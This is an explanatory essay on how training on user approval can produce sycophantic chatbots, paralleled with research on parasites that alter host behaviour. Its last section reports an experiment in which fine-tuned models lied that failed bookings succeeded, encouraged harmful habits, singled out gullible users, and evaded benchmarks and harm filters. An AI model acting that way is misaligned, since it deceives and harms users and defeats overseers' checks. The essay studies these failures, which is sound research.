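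Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing reply is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on outsiders' ratings. They didn't test this, but it would be worth testing because users who give a thumbs-up are always rating answers to their own prompts.

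### Is the covariance positive in practice?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions with a user's mistaken guess added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

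On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for three reward models, the largest more than ten times the size of the smallest. So approval usually favours the truth on these questions, but the exceptions are frequent. Companies' own reward models are often much larger and may do better or worse.

They then used best-of-N to check whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, and drew the replies from a separate model not used to measure the gap. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. This is compatible with the finding that most prompts favour correction, because a count of prompts doesn't show how much sycophancy changes on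 each one.

Honesty is easier to reward on factual questions, because a rater can look up the answer. For personal matters, the largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Typical cases include a chatbot confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, calling a user's partner toxic, or writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

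The classifier was applied to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern held across topics.

*Who's in Charge?* also examines conversations with signs that the harm had actually occurred. Users who seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, reports this as a general tendency for ratings to drop once users had acted. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, so regret can correct the signal only when people find out that something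 went wrong.

These ratings don't directly measure the covariance. The formula compares different replies to the same prompt, whereas the thumbs data come from different conversations with different users. Users who ask for a verdict on their partner may rate more generously than users whose code won't run, whatever the chatbot tells them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply, and that a rating applies to a whole conversation. The people who click the buttons are also self-selected. The classifier makes mistakes too. Severe disempowerment turns up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations, and a reader who commented on the summary suspected that false alarms could outnumber real cases.

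One test in the same research does compare replies to the same prompt, and it found almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues built 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-N with one of Anthropic's own preference models (reward models), which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. As N grew, the rate of disempowering replies barely changed in either direction, though the program that graded the replies was noisy and could have hidden a modest effect. If raw user approval does favour disempowering replies, this preference model retained little of that preference. It didn't disfavour them either, so training on it would leave the behaviour roughly unchanged.

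The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring the gap for personal advice, because each participant was randomly assigned one kind of reply. Participants who imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit read either GPT-4o's original reply, which sided with them, or GPT-4o's rewrite of it in the same style with the opposite verdict. Those who discussed a quarrel of their own talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

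Besides rating the sycophantic replies higher in quality, people trusted them more, rating the chatbot's competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its morality 6 to 9 percent higher. In one experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery swayed both groups equally. The sycophantic replies also discouraged reconciliation. After reading one, 50 percent of people apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply.

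Because the experiments had no neutral condition, the gap could come from people liking support or from people disliking criticism. Selecting on approval would favour support over criticism either way, but if supportive and neutral replies scored the same, training would mostly remove criticism and wouldn't add praise. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

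Critics have also questioned Cheng and colleagues' use of human advice as a baseline for showing that chatbots flatter too much. In a published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team agrees that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The objection doesn't apply to the ratings, which compare one chatbot reply with another.

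The evidence for a positive covariance is good for advice about quarrels and mixed for factual questions. It is weakest for the reward models that companies actually use, and outsiders have seen very little of those.

### Selection of flattery and selection for flattery

A positive covariance shows that flattery will spread, but it doesn't show what causes the spread. Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* whatever becomes more common from selection *for* the property that made it more common. His example is a toy that sorts balls by size, in which the smallest balls are green. The toy shows selection of the green balls, but selection for smallness.

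The same thing can happen to a chatbot. Suppose users give clear replies one extra point and don't care about flattery, but 80 percent of flattering replies are clear, compared with 40 percent of the others. With β = 1, training raises the share of flattering replies from 10 to 13.5 percent. Flattery's covariance with the weight is positive, and the formula correctly predicts the rise, although no user rewarded flattery. The rise is a by-product of selection for clarity. Among clear replies alone, the share that flatter is 18 percent both before and after training, so flattery has no advantage once clarity is held fixed.

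Frank gives a version of the Price equation for several traits that separates a trait's own effect on fitness from its association with other traits. It multiplies the covariances among the traits by a list of slopes, each of which measures how fitness changes with one trait while the others stay the same. A trait with a slope of zero can still become more common if it tends to occur with a trait that has a positive slope. The slopes indicate which traits are selected for only if the list includes every trait that affects fitness. For example, if only clarity raised approval but flattery tended to occur with it, an analysis that left out clarity would give flattery a positive slope and make it look like the cause.

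The main measurement by Shapira and colleagues may not separate agreement from tone, because the agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions. They note that the reward models might have favoured an encouraging or assertive style, and that they didn't control for length or strength of feeling. They also cite an earlier study, led by Mrinank Sharma before the work on disempowerment, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after it controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This suggests selection for agreement itself, although qualities the study didn't control for could still explain some of the preference.

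Cheng and colleagues have stronger evidence, since they changed the verdict and kept the style close to the original. Separately, they made some replies warm and chatty and others neutral and machine-like. The verdict affected the quality ratings, but warmth had no clear effect. So people were rewarding the support itself, at least in these quarrels. This doesn't show how flattery became common in any particular chatbot. Its training may have rewarded warmth, clarity or something else, and increased flattery as a side effect. Experiments that train a model only to be warmer are relevant to that possibility.

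Researchers don't always use "by-product" in this sense. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" that come from users. If those signals reward sycophancy directly, then training selects for it, and it is a by-product only in the sense that the company never planned it.

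### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that works whichever property approval was favouring. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, training subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of every reply that endorses it. The right size for the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if the logarithm is negative. In the worked example with a gap of 0.5, λ comes to exactly 0.5, and flattery stays at 10 percent for any β. Where flattery rides on clarity, the penalty is about 0.34. It cancels the rise in flattery and still lets training favour clear replies over unclear ones.

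Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the training was meant to achieve. But it only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the base policy already flatters in 10 percent of its replies because of its pre-training text, the corrected model will flatter as often.

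The correction also needs a program that can recognise agreement during training, and agreement is often implicit. A reply can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections to it. Any detector will make errors, and selection on approval may then favour flattery that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar penalty, but nobody has tested whether the minimal version preserves more of the model's other qualities. It is also unclear how to apply the correction to a quarrel, where there is no false belief to look up.

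Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts, large enough to stop sycophancy from rising on average. In the example with 2 percent gameable users, average flattery falls from 10 to 2.4 percent without any correction, so the single penalty would be zero. The gameable users would still get flattery in 45 percent of their replies.

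## The biologists' dispute over parasites that change host behaviour

Crickets that carry hairworms jump into water, where the worms breed, and some freshwater crustaceans that carry the larva of a bird parasite swim up instead of down. Biologists have argued for decades over whether parasites evolved to cause such behaviour, which helps them spread, or whether it is a by-product of infection. A chatbot's flattery can likewise be a by-product when users reward clarity.

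### The manipulation hypothesis

Many parasitic worms need more than one host. A larva grows in an intermediate host, such as a small crustacean, but can breed only in a definitive host, such as a bird that eats the crustacean. Suppose some larvae carry a gene that makes their hosts a little bolder. Birds catch more of those hosts, so more copies of the gene reach the next generation, and boldness becomes more common among infected crustaceans. This is adaptive manipulation, a change in host behaviour that evolved because it helps the parasite spread. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, say that a 1972 paper by Holmes and Bethel established the field on this idea.

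Richard Dawkins gave the idea a general form in his book *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as size, colour and behaviour. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it, so a cricket's leap into water can be a trait of the worm inside it. Biologists can test this, because differences between the parasites' genes should produce differences in the hosts' behaviour.

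None of the biologists in the dispute thinks that parasites intend anything. *Toxoplasma gondii*, the most famous supposed manipulator, is a single cell, and a virus is not even a cell. In the book review *Host manipulation by parasites*, Cloutier (2013) notes that parasite evolution has no goal or direction. The biologists disagree about how a host behaviour became common and what triggers it.

Infected hosts may behave oddly for reasons other than adaptive manipulation by the parasite. Infection may damage the host or inflame its brain, which would make the odd behaviour a by-product. The host may be acting in its own interest, for example by eating more to replace the energy the parasite takes. Or the behaviour may have come first, since bold animals may pick up more parasites. Researchers can rule out this last possibility by infecting animals experimentally instead of collecting ones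 that are already infected. Poulin and Maure found that about half of the studies on parasitic worms used experimental infection in the 1990s, but fewer than a tenth did in the early 2010s.

According to Poulin (2000), parasitologists liked the manipulation hypothesis because it explained puzzling observations elegantly and put parasites "in the driver's seat". Critics began to argue for other explanations only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

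### Poulin's four criteria

Robert Poulin, one of those critics, objected in a 1995 review, *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, that researchers often relied on intuition when they called a change adaptive. He proposed that a change should count as an adaptation only if it was complex, showed signs of "purposive design" and had been shown to raise the fitness of the parasite or the host. He also considered a change more likely to be an adaptation if it had arisen independently in several lineages.

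Complex changes in a host suggest adaptation because damage rarely produces several changes that work together. One nematode worm makes its ant host look like a berry, and the ant also perches in plain view of the birds the worm needs to reach. Illness alone seems unlikely to do both. But a simple trigger may start a complicated routine the host already has, and a change as simple as moving more can still be an adaptation.

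"Purposive design" refers to the fit between the change and what the parasite needs, and doesn't imply a designer. The ant's berry-like disguise fits because birds eat berries. But people are good at finding a fit after the fact. A cricket's leap into water suits the hairworm, but Cloutier suggests it might also suit the cricket, which gets rid of the worm and may survive.

If several parasites separately evolved the same effect on their hosts, the effect is less likely to be a coincidence. De Roode and Lefèvre (2012), in *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, apply the same reasoning to hosts. They conclude that bringing resin into nests evolved to combat disease, because wood ants and honeybees evolved the habit separately and resin inhibits microbes. However, a side effect that many parasites share can look like an effect that each evolved independently. All parasites take energy from their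 hosts, and many kinds of animal take more risks when hungry.

For a parasite in an intermediate host, raising fitness mostly means improving transmission. Poulin and Maure call improved transmission the "acid test" of adaptive manipulation, but researchers have seldom run that test. In their survey of 138 pairings of host and parasitic worm, only 26 had been tested for whether predators caught more infected animals. A change in behaviour that doesn't improve transmission under realistic conditions is probably not an adaptation of the parasite, but one that does could still be a by-product of infection.

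### One tapeworm in two hosts

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, then in a fish called the three-spined stickleback, and finally in a bird. Experiments on the first two hosts point to different answers.

The larva needs time to develop in the copepod before it can infect a fish, and it dies if a fish eats the copepod too early. *Behavior out of control* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2019) describes how infected copepods at first behave in ways that make them harder to catch. Once the larva can infect a fish, they become more active and easier to catch. Lethargy from illness might explain the early phase, but not why activity rises just as the larva becomes infective.

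Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, put the two stages into conflict. They exposed copepods to one or two larvae, either on the same day or a week apart, so that some copepods carried an infective larva alongside one that wasn't ready. Those copepods behaved in the way that suited the infective larva, even though being eaten would kill the younger one.

In *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* (2019), Hafer-Hahmann also bred the tapeworm for its effect on copepods, selecting some lines for stronger manipulation and others for weaker over three generations. The lines diverged, which shows that the effect on the host is heritable in the parasite, as Dawkins's idea requires. She found no obvious disadvantage to the parasite.

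The breeding experiment shows that selection can change the trait, but not that selection produced it in nature, because side effects can be heritable too. For example, if fast-growing larvae made copepods hungrier, breeding for active copepods could favour fast growth. Still, together with the switch at the infective stage, the result makes a good case for adaptive manipulation in the copepod.

Infected sticklebacks also take more risks, which should help the tapeworm reach a bird. Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, tested whether hunger was the reason. They infected fish twice, so that an infective tapeworm shared a fish with a younger one. If the young worm were manipulating the fish, it should have made the fish more careful, but the two worms' effects on risk-taking added up, as they would if both were only draining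 energy. They then compared fed and starved fish and found that feeding made infected fish more cautious, much as it did uninfected ones. They concluded that energy drain explained most of the change in risk-taking.

Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023) used a mathematical model in *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* to see how much hunger alone could change a host's behaviour. Their simulated young fish has hormones that control its appetite, growth and metabolism. The parasite only takes energy, at a constant rate of up to 75 percent of the fish's own metabolic rate, and cannot influence the hormones directly. For each combination of body size, energy reserves and food supply, a program finds the hormone levels that give the fish its best chance of surviving to adulthood.

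Infected fish in the model ate more, and predators caught more of them because they spent more time foraging. Where food was plentiful, they also grew faster and stored more energy than uninfected fish, which biologists have often taken as a sign of manipulation. Where food was scarce, heavily parasitised fish grew more slowly but still took more risks. Once a parasite was ready to move to its next host, its expected rate of transmission rose with the amount of energy it took.

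The model shows that an animal acting in its own interest can produce a complex change that benefits its parasite. The model also weakens the evidence from timing. If a parasite starts taking more energy when it becomes infective, its host will take more risks at the right moment without any special signal. But energy drain doesn't easily explain why infected copepods are harder to catch before the parasite becomes infective.

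### A meta-analysis of 207 studies

Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, examined whether the pattern in copepods is common. She combined 1,635 measurements from 207 studies of parasitic worms that spread when a predator eats their host. The measurements covered the hosts' activity, habitat choice, reactions to predators, social behaviour and appearance. She expressed each difference between infected and uninfected hosts in standard deviations, and scored it as positive if it would make the infected animal easier to catch.

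Mature worms, those ready for their next host, shifted their current host's behaviour by 0.72 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 1.09. For immature worms, the shift was 0.08, and the interval included zero. On average, immature worms neither protect their hosts nor expose them, and the early protection seen in copepods may be limited to certain species. When mature and immature worms shared a host, the shift was about as large as with mature worms alone.

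Studies that measured predation directly found a shift of about 1.04 for mature worms, so changes in behaviour may be a fair guide to the risk of being eaten. This estimate comes from only 32 papers. The shift was larger in naturally infected animals (0.85) than in those infected by researchers (0.47). Some of the naturally infected animals may have behaved oddly before they became infected, although including the method of infection didn't clearly improve the statistical model.

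The published record probably exaggerates these effects. Less precise studies, which are usually small, tended to report larger effects in the direction the manipulation hypothesis predicted, with hosts easier to catch when the worms were mature and harder to catch when they were immature. Journals may be rejecting studies that find no effect, or researchers may not be submitting them. Hafer-Hahmann's estimates include a correction for this bias.

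Relatedness among the worm species explained only 0.3 percent of the variation, so closely related species were barely more alike than distant ones. Hafer-Hahmann considers this consistent with manipulation having evolved many times. A general reaction to infection could also produce this pattern, because it would depend on the host rather than the worm's ancestry.

Theories of adaptive manipulation also predict that the strength of manipulation depends on how much danger the host already faces. If the right predators are plentiful, a worm gains little by making its host easier to catch. Hafer-Hahmann found no clear sign of this, but she had to rely on rough substitutes for predation, such as the host's size and place in the food chain.

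Biologists disagree about how to distinguish side effects from manipulation, so the meta-analysis included any change in host behaviour that could plausibly help the parasite spread. It therefore shows that such changes are widespread and depend on the parasite's stage, but it can't show how many of them are adaptations.

### *Toxoplasma* and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma* infects many warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Early experiments found that infected rats and mice lost their usual fear of cat odour. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains*, stressed that this change seemed specific to cats. They reported that infected rats still responded normally to the odour of other predators and behaved normally in tests of anxiety, social behaviour and smell, which makes general illness an unlikely explanation.

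Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, challenged that account with a large set of tests on mice. When they first offered bobcat urine alone, infected mice were clearly attracted to it, while uninfected mice varied in their responses. This result by itself would have confirmed the familiar account.

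Next, the researchers gave the mice a choice of bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea pig urine and bedding from their own cage. Infected mice showed no special interest in the bobcat urine, but they spent more time than uninfected mice exploring the fox and guinea pig urine. When they placed an anaesthetised rat in an arena, uninfected mice stayed in their shelter, while infected mice were more willing to come out. Infected mice also explored more in general and quickly approached an experimenter's hand.

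These changes were stronger in mice with more *Toxoplasma* cysts in their brains, and those mice also had more inflammation. The cysts were scattered widely and didn't concentrate in the regions that control fear of predators. Boillat and colleagues also infected mice with mutant parasites that couldn't export certain proteins into the host's cells. These mutants had little effect on behaviour, but they also formed far fewer cysts. Another mutant exported the proteins normally but also formed far fewer cysts, and it had just as little effect. The experiment therefore couldn't separate a direct effect of the proteins from the effects of a milder infection.

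The gut parasite *Eimeria vermiformis* infects mice without entering their brains and needs no predator to complete its life cycle, but infected mice still avoid predators less. An infection can evidently reduce fear even when the parasite gains nothing from it.

But inflammation may not be the whole explanation for *Toxoplasma*. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites (*Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*). A 2021 review, *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, reports that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the behavioural effects, but so does blocking molecular changes in small regions of the brain, which is unlikely to affect the number of cysts. The review suggests that the behavioural change may be specific to cats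 in some host species and general in others. That could explain why House and colleagues got different results in rats than Boillat and colleagues did in mice.

Boillat and colleagues still regard the change as adaptive. *Toxoplasma* can also spread without sexual reproduction when other predators or scavengers eat an infected animal, so a general loss of fear might help it. A 2025 review, *Comprehensive analysis of Toxoplasma gondii migration routes and tissue dissemination*, also describes a broad loss of fear and calls it an adaptive strategy. But if both specific and general changes count as adaptations, testing for specificity does little to show whether a change is adaptive. Researchers would have to decide before testing which predators help the parasite, and by how much.

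Evidence about transmission in the wild would help more, but it is missing. The experiments above measured how rodents behaved around odours, a hand or an unconscious rat. They don't show that wild cats catch more infected rodents than uninfected ones.

### Finding the cause in the parasite

Another approach is to look for what the parasite does to the host's body. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argue that most research skips this step. A typical study shows that an animal is infected and that its brain chemistry has changed, but not that the parasite released anything to change it. The change might instead have come from the host's immune response or from the body restoring its normal balance.

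Herbison and colleagues compare this with knowing that smoking raises dopamine in the brain without having heard of nicotine. They want researchers to find the substance a parasite releases, which they call the "manipulation factor", and the part of the parasite that makes it. Their clearest example is the jewel wasp, which injects venom into a cockroach's brain. The venom disrupts particular nerve cells, and the cockroach no longer walks on its own but lets the wasp lead it to a burrow.

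In 2011, Kelli Hoover and colleagues traced a behaviour of spongy moth caterpillars to a single gene in a baculovirus that infects them. Infected caterpillars climb trees and die high up, where their bodies break down and drip virus onto the leaves below. The gene, *egt*, makes an enzyme that inactivates one of the caterpillar's moulting hormones. Caterpillars infected with a virus that lacked the gene died lower down, and putting the gene back restored the climbing.

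This is strong evidence for an extended phenotype, because the researchers changed only the parasite's genes and the host's behaviour changed. It doesn't show exactly how the gene works. In 2015 Yue Han and colleagues found that in another moth species the gene made caterpillars more likely to die high up by keeping them alive longer. The gene might therefore give caterpillars time to climb rather than make them climb.

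Researchers can also remove the whole parasite. In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset (2024) studied the crustaceans that swim upwards when they carry a bird parasite. The larva is bright orange and visible through the host's shell, so the researchers could aim a laser at it without killing the host. The laser killed 84 of 110 larvae. The researchers used the hosts of the other 26 to check whether the laser itself had an effect.

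One to two months later, crustaceans with dead larvae still swam upwards as much as those with live ones, although an immune enzyme and the level of lactate in the brain had returned to normal. Earlier work had suggested that high lactate caused the upward swimming, but the swimming evidently doesn't depend on lactate staying high. Perrot-Minnot and colleagues suggest that a lasting change would let the parasite manipulate its host with few resources, because it wouldn't have to keep producing a signal. However, permanent damage would produce the same results.

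### Passive manipulation as the starting assumption

The most recent challenge is *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026), in which the biologist Philip Starks discusses the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* and *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives in its abdomen. Infected workers leave their nests, gather in groups and survive the winter. In spring they join established nests, where the parasite can infect the young. Popular articles have called these wasps zombies. Starks cites Jean-François Doherty's *When fiction becomes fact* (2020), which warned that such language exaggerates what parasites do and hides the biology.

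Starks distinguishes active manipulation, in which the parasite produces a specific signal that directs the host, from passive manipulation, in which infection sets off an existing host response that happens to help the parasite. He thinks biologists should treat passive manipulation as the null model, the simpler explanation they keep until evidence rules it out. He borrows the principle from Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining animal behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough.

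Healthy wasps do most of what infected ones do. Some females that emerge early leave the nest, gather with others and survive the winter, and some later adopt or take over nests that other wasps started. Gene activity in the brains of infected workers also shifts towards that of future queens. Infection may therefore trigger a normal sequence of behaviour in workers that would not otherwise show it. Starks concedes that nobody has documented the whole sequence in a single uninfected wasp.

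He also describes an old experiment from his laboratory, in which researchers inserted a sterile two-millimetre piece of nylon into the abdomens of worker wasps. The nylon roughly imitated a parasite's physical presence but couldn't release any signal. Control wasps were anaesthetised, weighed and prodded, but had no implant. Each of 13 nests supplied one wasp with an implant and one control. Six of the wasps with implants deserted their nests, compared with one of the controls.

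An archived slide gives a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but the original test is lost. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07. Each pair of wasps came from the same nest, so a paired test would be more suitable. It gives 0.06 if the control that deserted came from the same nest as one of the six, and 0.13 if it didn't. The result is suggestive, but 26 wasps are too few to settle much.

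In a separate comparison, 34 implanted wasps used less energy than 16 controls. Starks has only the figures and notes from that work, not the full data. The controls had no wound, so either the injury or the presence of the nylon could have caused the changes. Starks presents the experiment as a source of hypotheses. At most, it shows that the first steps of the infected wasps' behaviour can occur without a living parasite. It doesn't test whether a real parasite adds a signal, or whether an implant would make wasps gather, survive the winter and join other nests.

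A passive mechanism also doesn't rule out selection. Suppose parasites differ in where they sit in the abdomen, and some positions make desertion more likely. Parasites in those positions would spread, even though the wasp's own response causes the desertion. Starks accepts that active manipulation may begin as a passive response, which parasites later evolve ways to strengthen or prolong. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about hunger. In the book that Cloutier reviewed, Thomas, Rigaud and Brodeur also consider whether manipulation originated in the host's own responses. Cloutier finds this more likely because parasites descend from free-living ancestors.

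A behaviour can therefore start as a by-product and later become an adaptation, but it need not. Hafer and Milinski point out that if a side effect already serves the parasite as well as possible, there is nothing for selection to improve. To show that a by-product has become an adaptation, researchers need evidence that parasites with a stronger effect on their hosts left more offspring because of that effect.

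### Tests for telling the two apart

No single test separates an adaptation from a by-product, but biologists can combine several, most of which have counterparts for chatbots:

- Benefit: Compare how often infected and uninfected animals reach the parasite's next host under realistic conditions. If the change brings no benefit, it is probably not an adaptation of the parasite.
- Specificity: Check whether the change is limited to situations in which it helps the parasite. This requires comparisons such as fox and guinea pig odour, and a prediction made in advance.
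- Timing: Measure behaviour before and after the parasite becomes infective. A switch from protecting the host to exposing it is better evidence than a steady increase in risk, which could come from growing damage or hunger.
- Dose: Vary the number of parasites. Starks expects a passive response to level off once infection passes a threshold, and an active one to keep growing. But in Boillat and colleagues' mice the change grew with the number of cysts and seemed to come from inflammation, so a graded response is weak evidence of an active signal.
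- Convergence: See whether unrelated parasites with the same needs produce the same change. Include parasites that would gain nothing from it, such as *Eimeria*, because if they produce it too, a shared side effect becomes more likely.
- Removal of the suspected cause: Delete a gene, kill the parasite or reduce the inflammation. If the behaviour returns to normal, whatever the researchers removed was helping to maintain it. If it doesn't, the cause may have left a lasting effect.
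- Sham treatment: Imitate one part of the infection, such as a wound or a foreign object, without the parasite. If the behaviour still appears, that part can produce it without a signal from the parasite. A second control group with only the wound would help show which part matters.
- Breeding for more or less of the trait: Select parasites by their effect on the host over several generations. A response shows that the effect is heritable. Researchers should also measure growth and other traits, in case selection acted on one of those and the host's behaviour merely changed with it.

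## Fine-tuning on feedback from users

Hafer-Hahmann bred tapeworms for three generations to see whether selection could change their effect on a host. The equivalent experiment for chatbots is to train a model on user approval for several rounds and see how it treats users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the first such experiment. A second language model simulated the users, because collecting real people's reactions to each new version would have been costly and, since the chatbot might become harmful, ethically doubtful.

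### Rounds of simulated thumbs

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, using openings from a pool of about 128,000. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

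The researchers updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users rarely provide. The updated chatbot then talked to new users, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They reported results for the version with the highest average rating, because a company would probably release that one. In early trials, a simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the outcome doesn't depend on KTO.

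### Four kinds of conversation

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to carry on. The chatbot began to encourage these users and stopped mentioning the consequences. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards considers taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her how to do it unnoticed.

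In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip.

Users in the advice setting were undecided about trying something risky, such as online bingo. Another model call estimated how likely they were to go ahead after hearing the chatbot's advice. Users who went ahead were happier and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step.

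The chatbot's behavior changed least in the political setting. It could infer a user's views from the question and already often agreed with them before training. By the end of training, it also agreed with extreme views.

Apart from that early agreement and some of the risky advice, the original model had behaved almost entirely well, yet serious harm appeared within a few rounds. Selection can't amplify a reply that never occurs, but even a cautious model's replies vary, and some are slightly more indulgent than others. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up such small differences. Each round would then make replies in general a little more indulgent, until encouragement that was once very unlikely became common.

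The lies about bookings fit the working definition of manipulation best, because they give the user a false belief and leave them without a ticket. Agreeing with users about politics fits less well, since it may not leave anyone worse off.

### A gameable minority

In those runs every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. That is plausible for the booking errors, which no user could see, but not for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice more highly. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of gameable users and others. Each user had a short profile, like the notes some chatbots keep in memory. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

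Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula predicts this result when something in the prompt distinguishes the two groups.

The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original profiles. They think the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model had to rely on what users wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable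 users and 20 percent with the others.

The colour result confirms that a model can use even a crude cue to target gameable users. When asked to write out its reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such text may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

### Benchmarks and remedies

A company that trained such a model would probably run standard tests before releasing it. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a user's hint changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The other checks whether the model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user says they like it or wrote it. Training often did not change the scores, even when all users were gameable. When 2 percent of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the scores matched those of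 the original model.

The harmful behaviour carried over to some other situations. It spread easily to new problems within a setting, and the model trained on risky advice also lied about bookings. The benchmarks missed it because their prompts were about trivia and poems, whereas the model had learned to respond to people with particular problems and profiles.

Mixing standard safety examples into every round did little to prevent the harm, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a company relying on those scores could have concluded that the model had become safer.

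They also had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations before training and throw out harmful ones. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one variant they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter looked mostly harmless, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

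In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception, but it still let many of these replies through. Users rated these replies higher than admissions of failure, so steering won the most approval once the filter had removed the lies. Users would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist, but they might never learn why the chatbot had questioned the trip.

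### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because of how the researchers had set them up. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward such replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conditions were also artificial. The booking system kept failing, and harmful choices led to pleasant experiences. Feedback was also plentiful, with a label on one conversation in eight.

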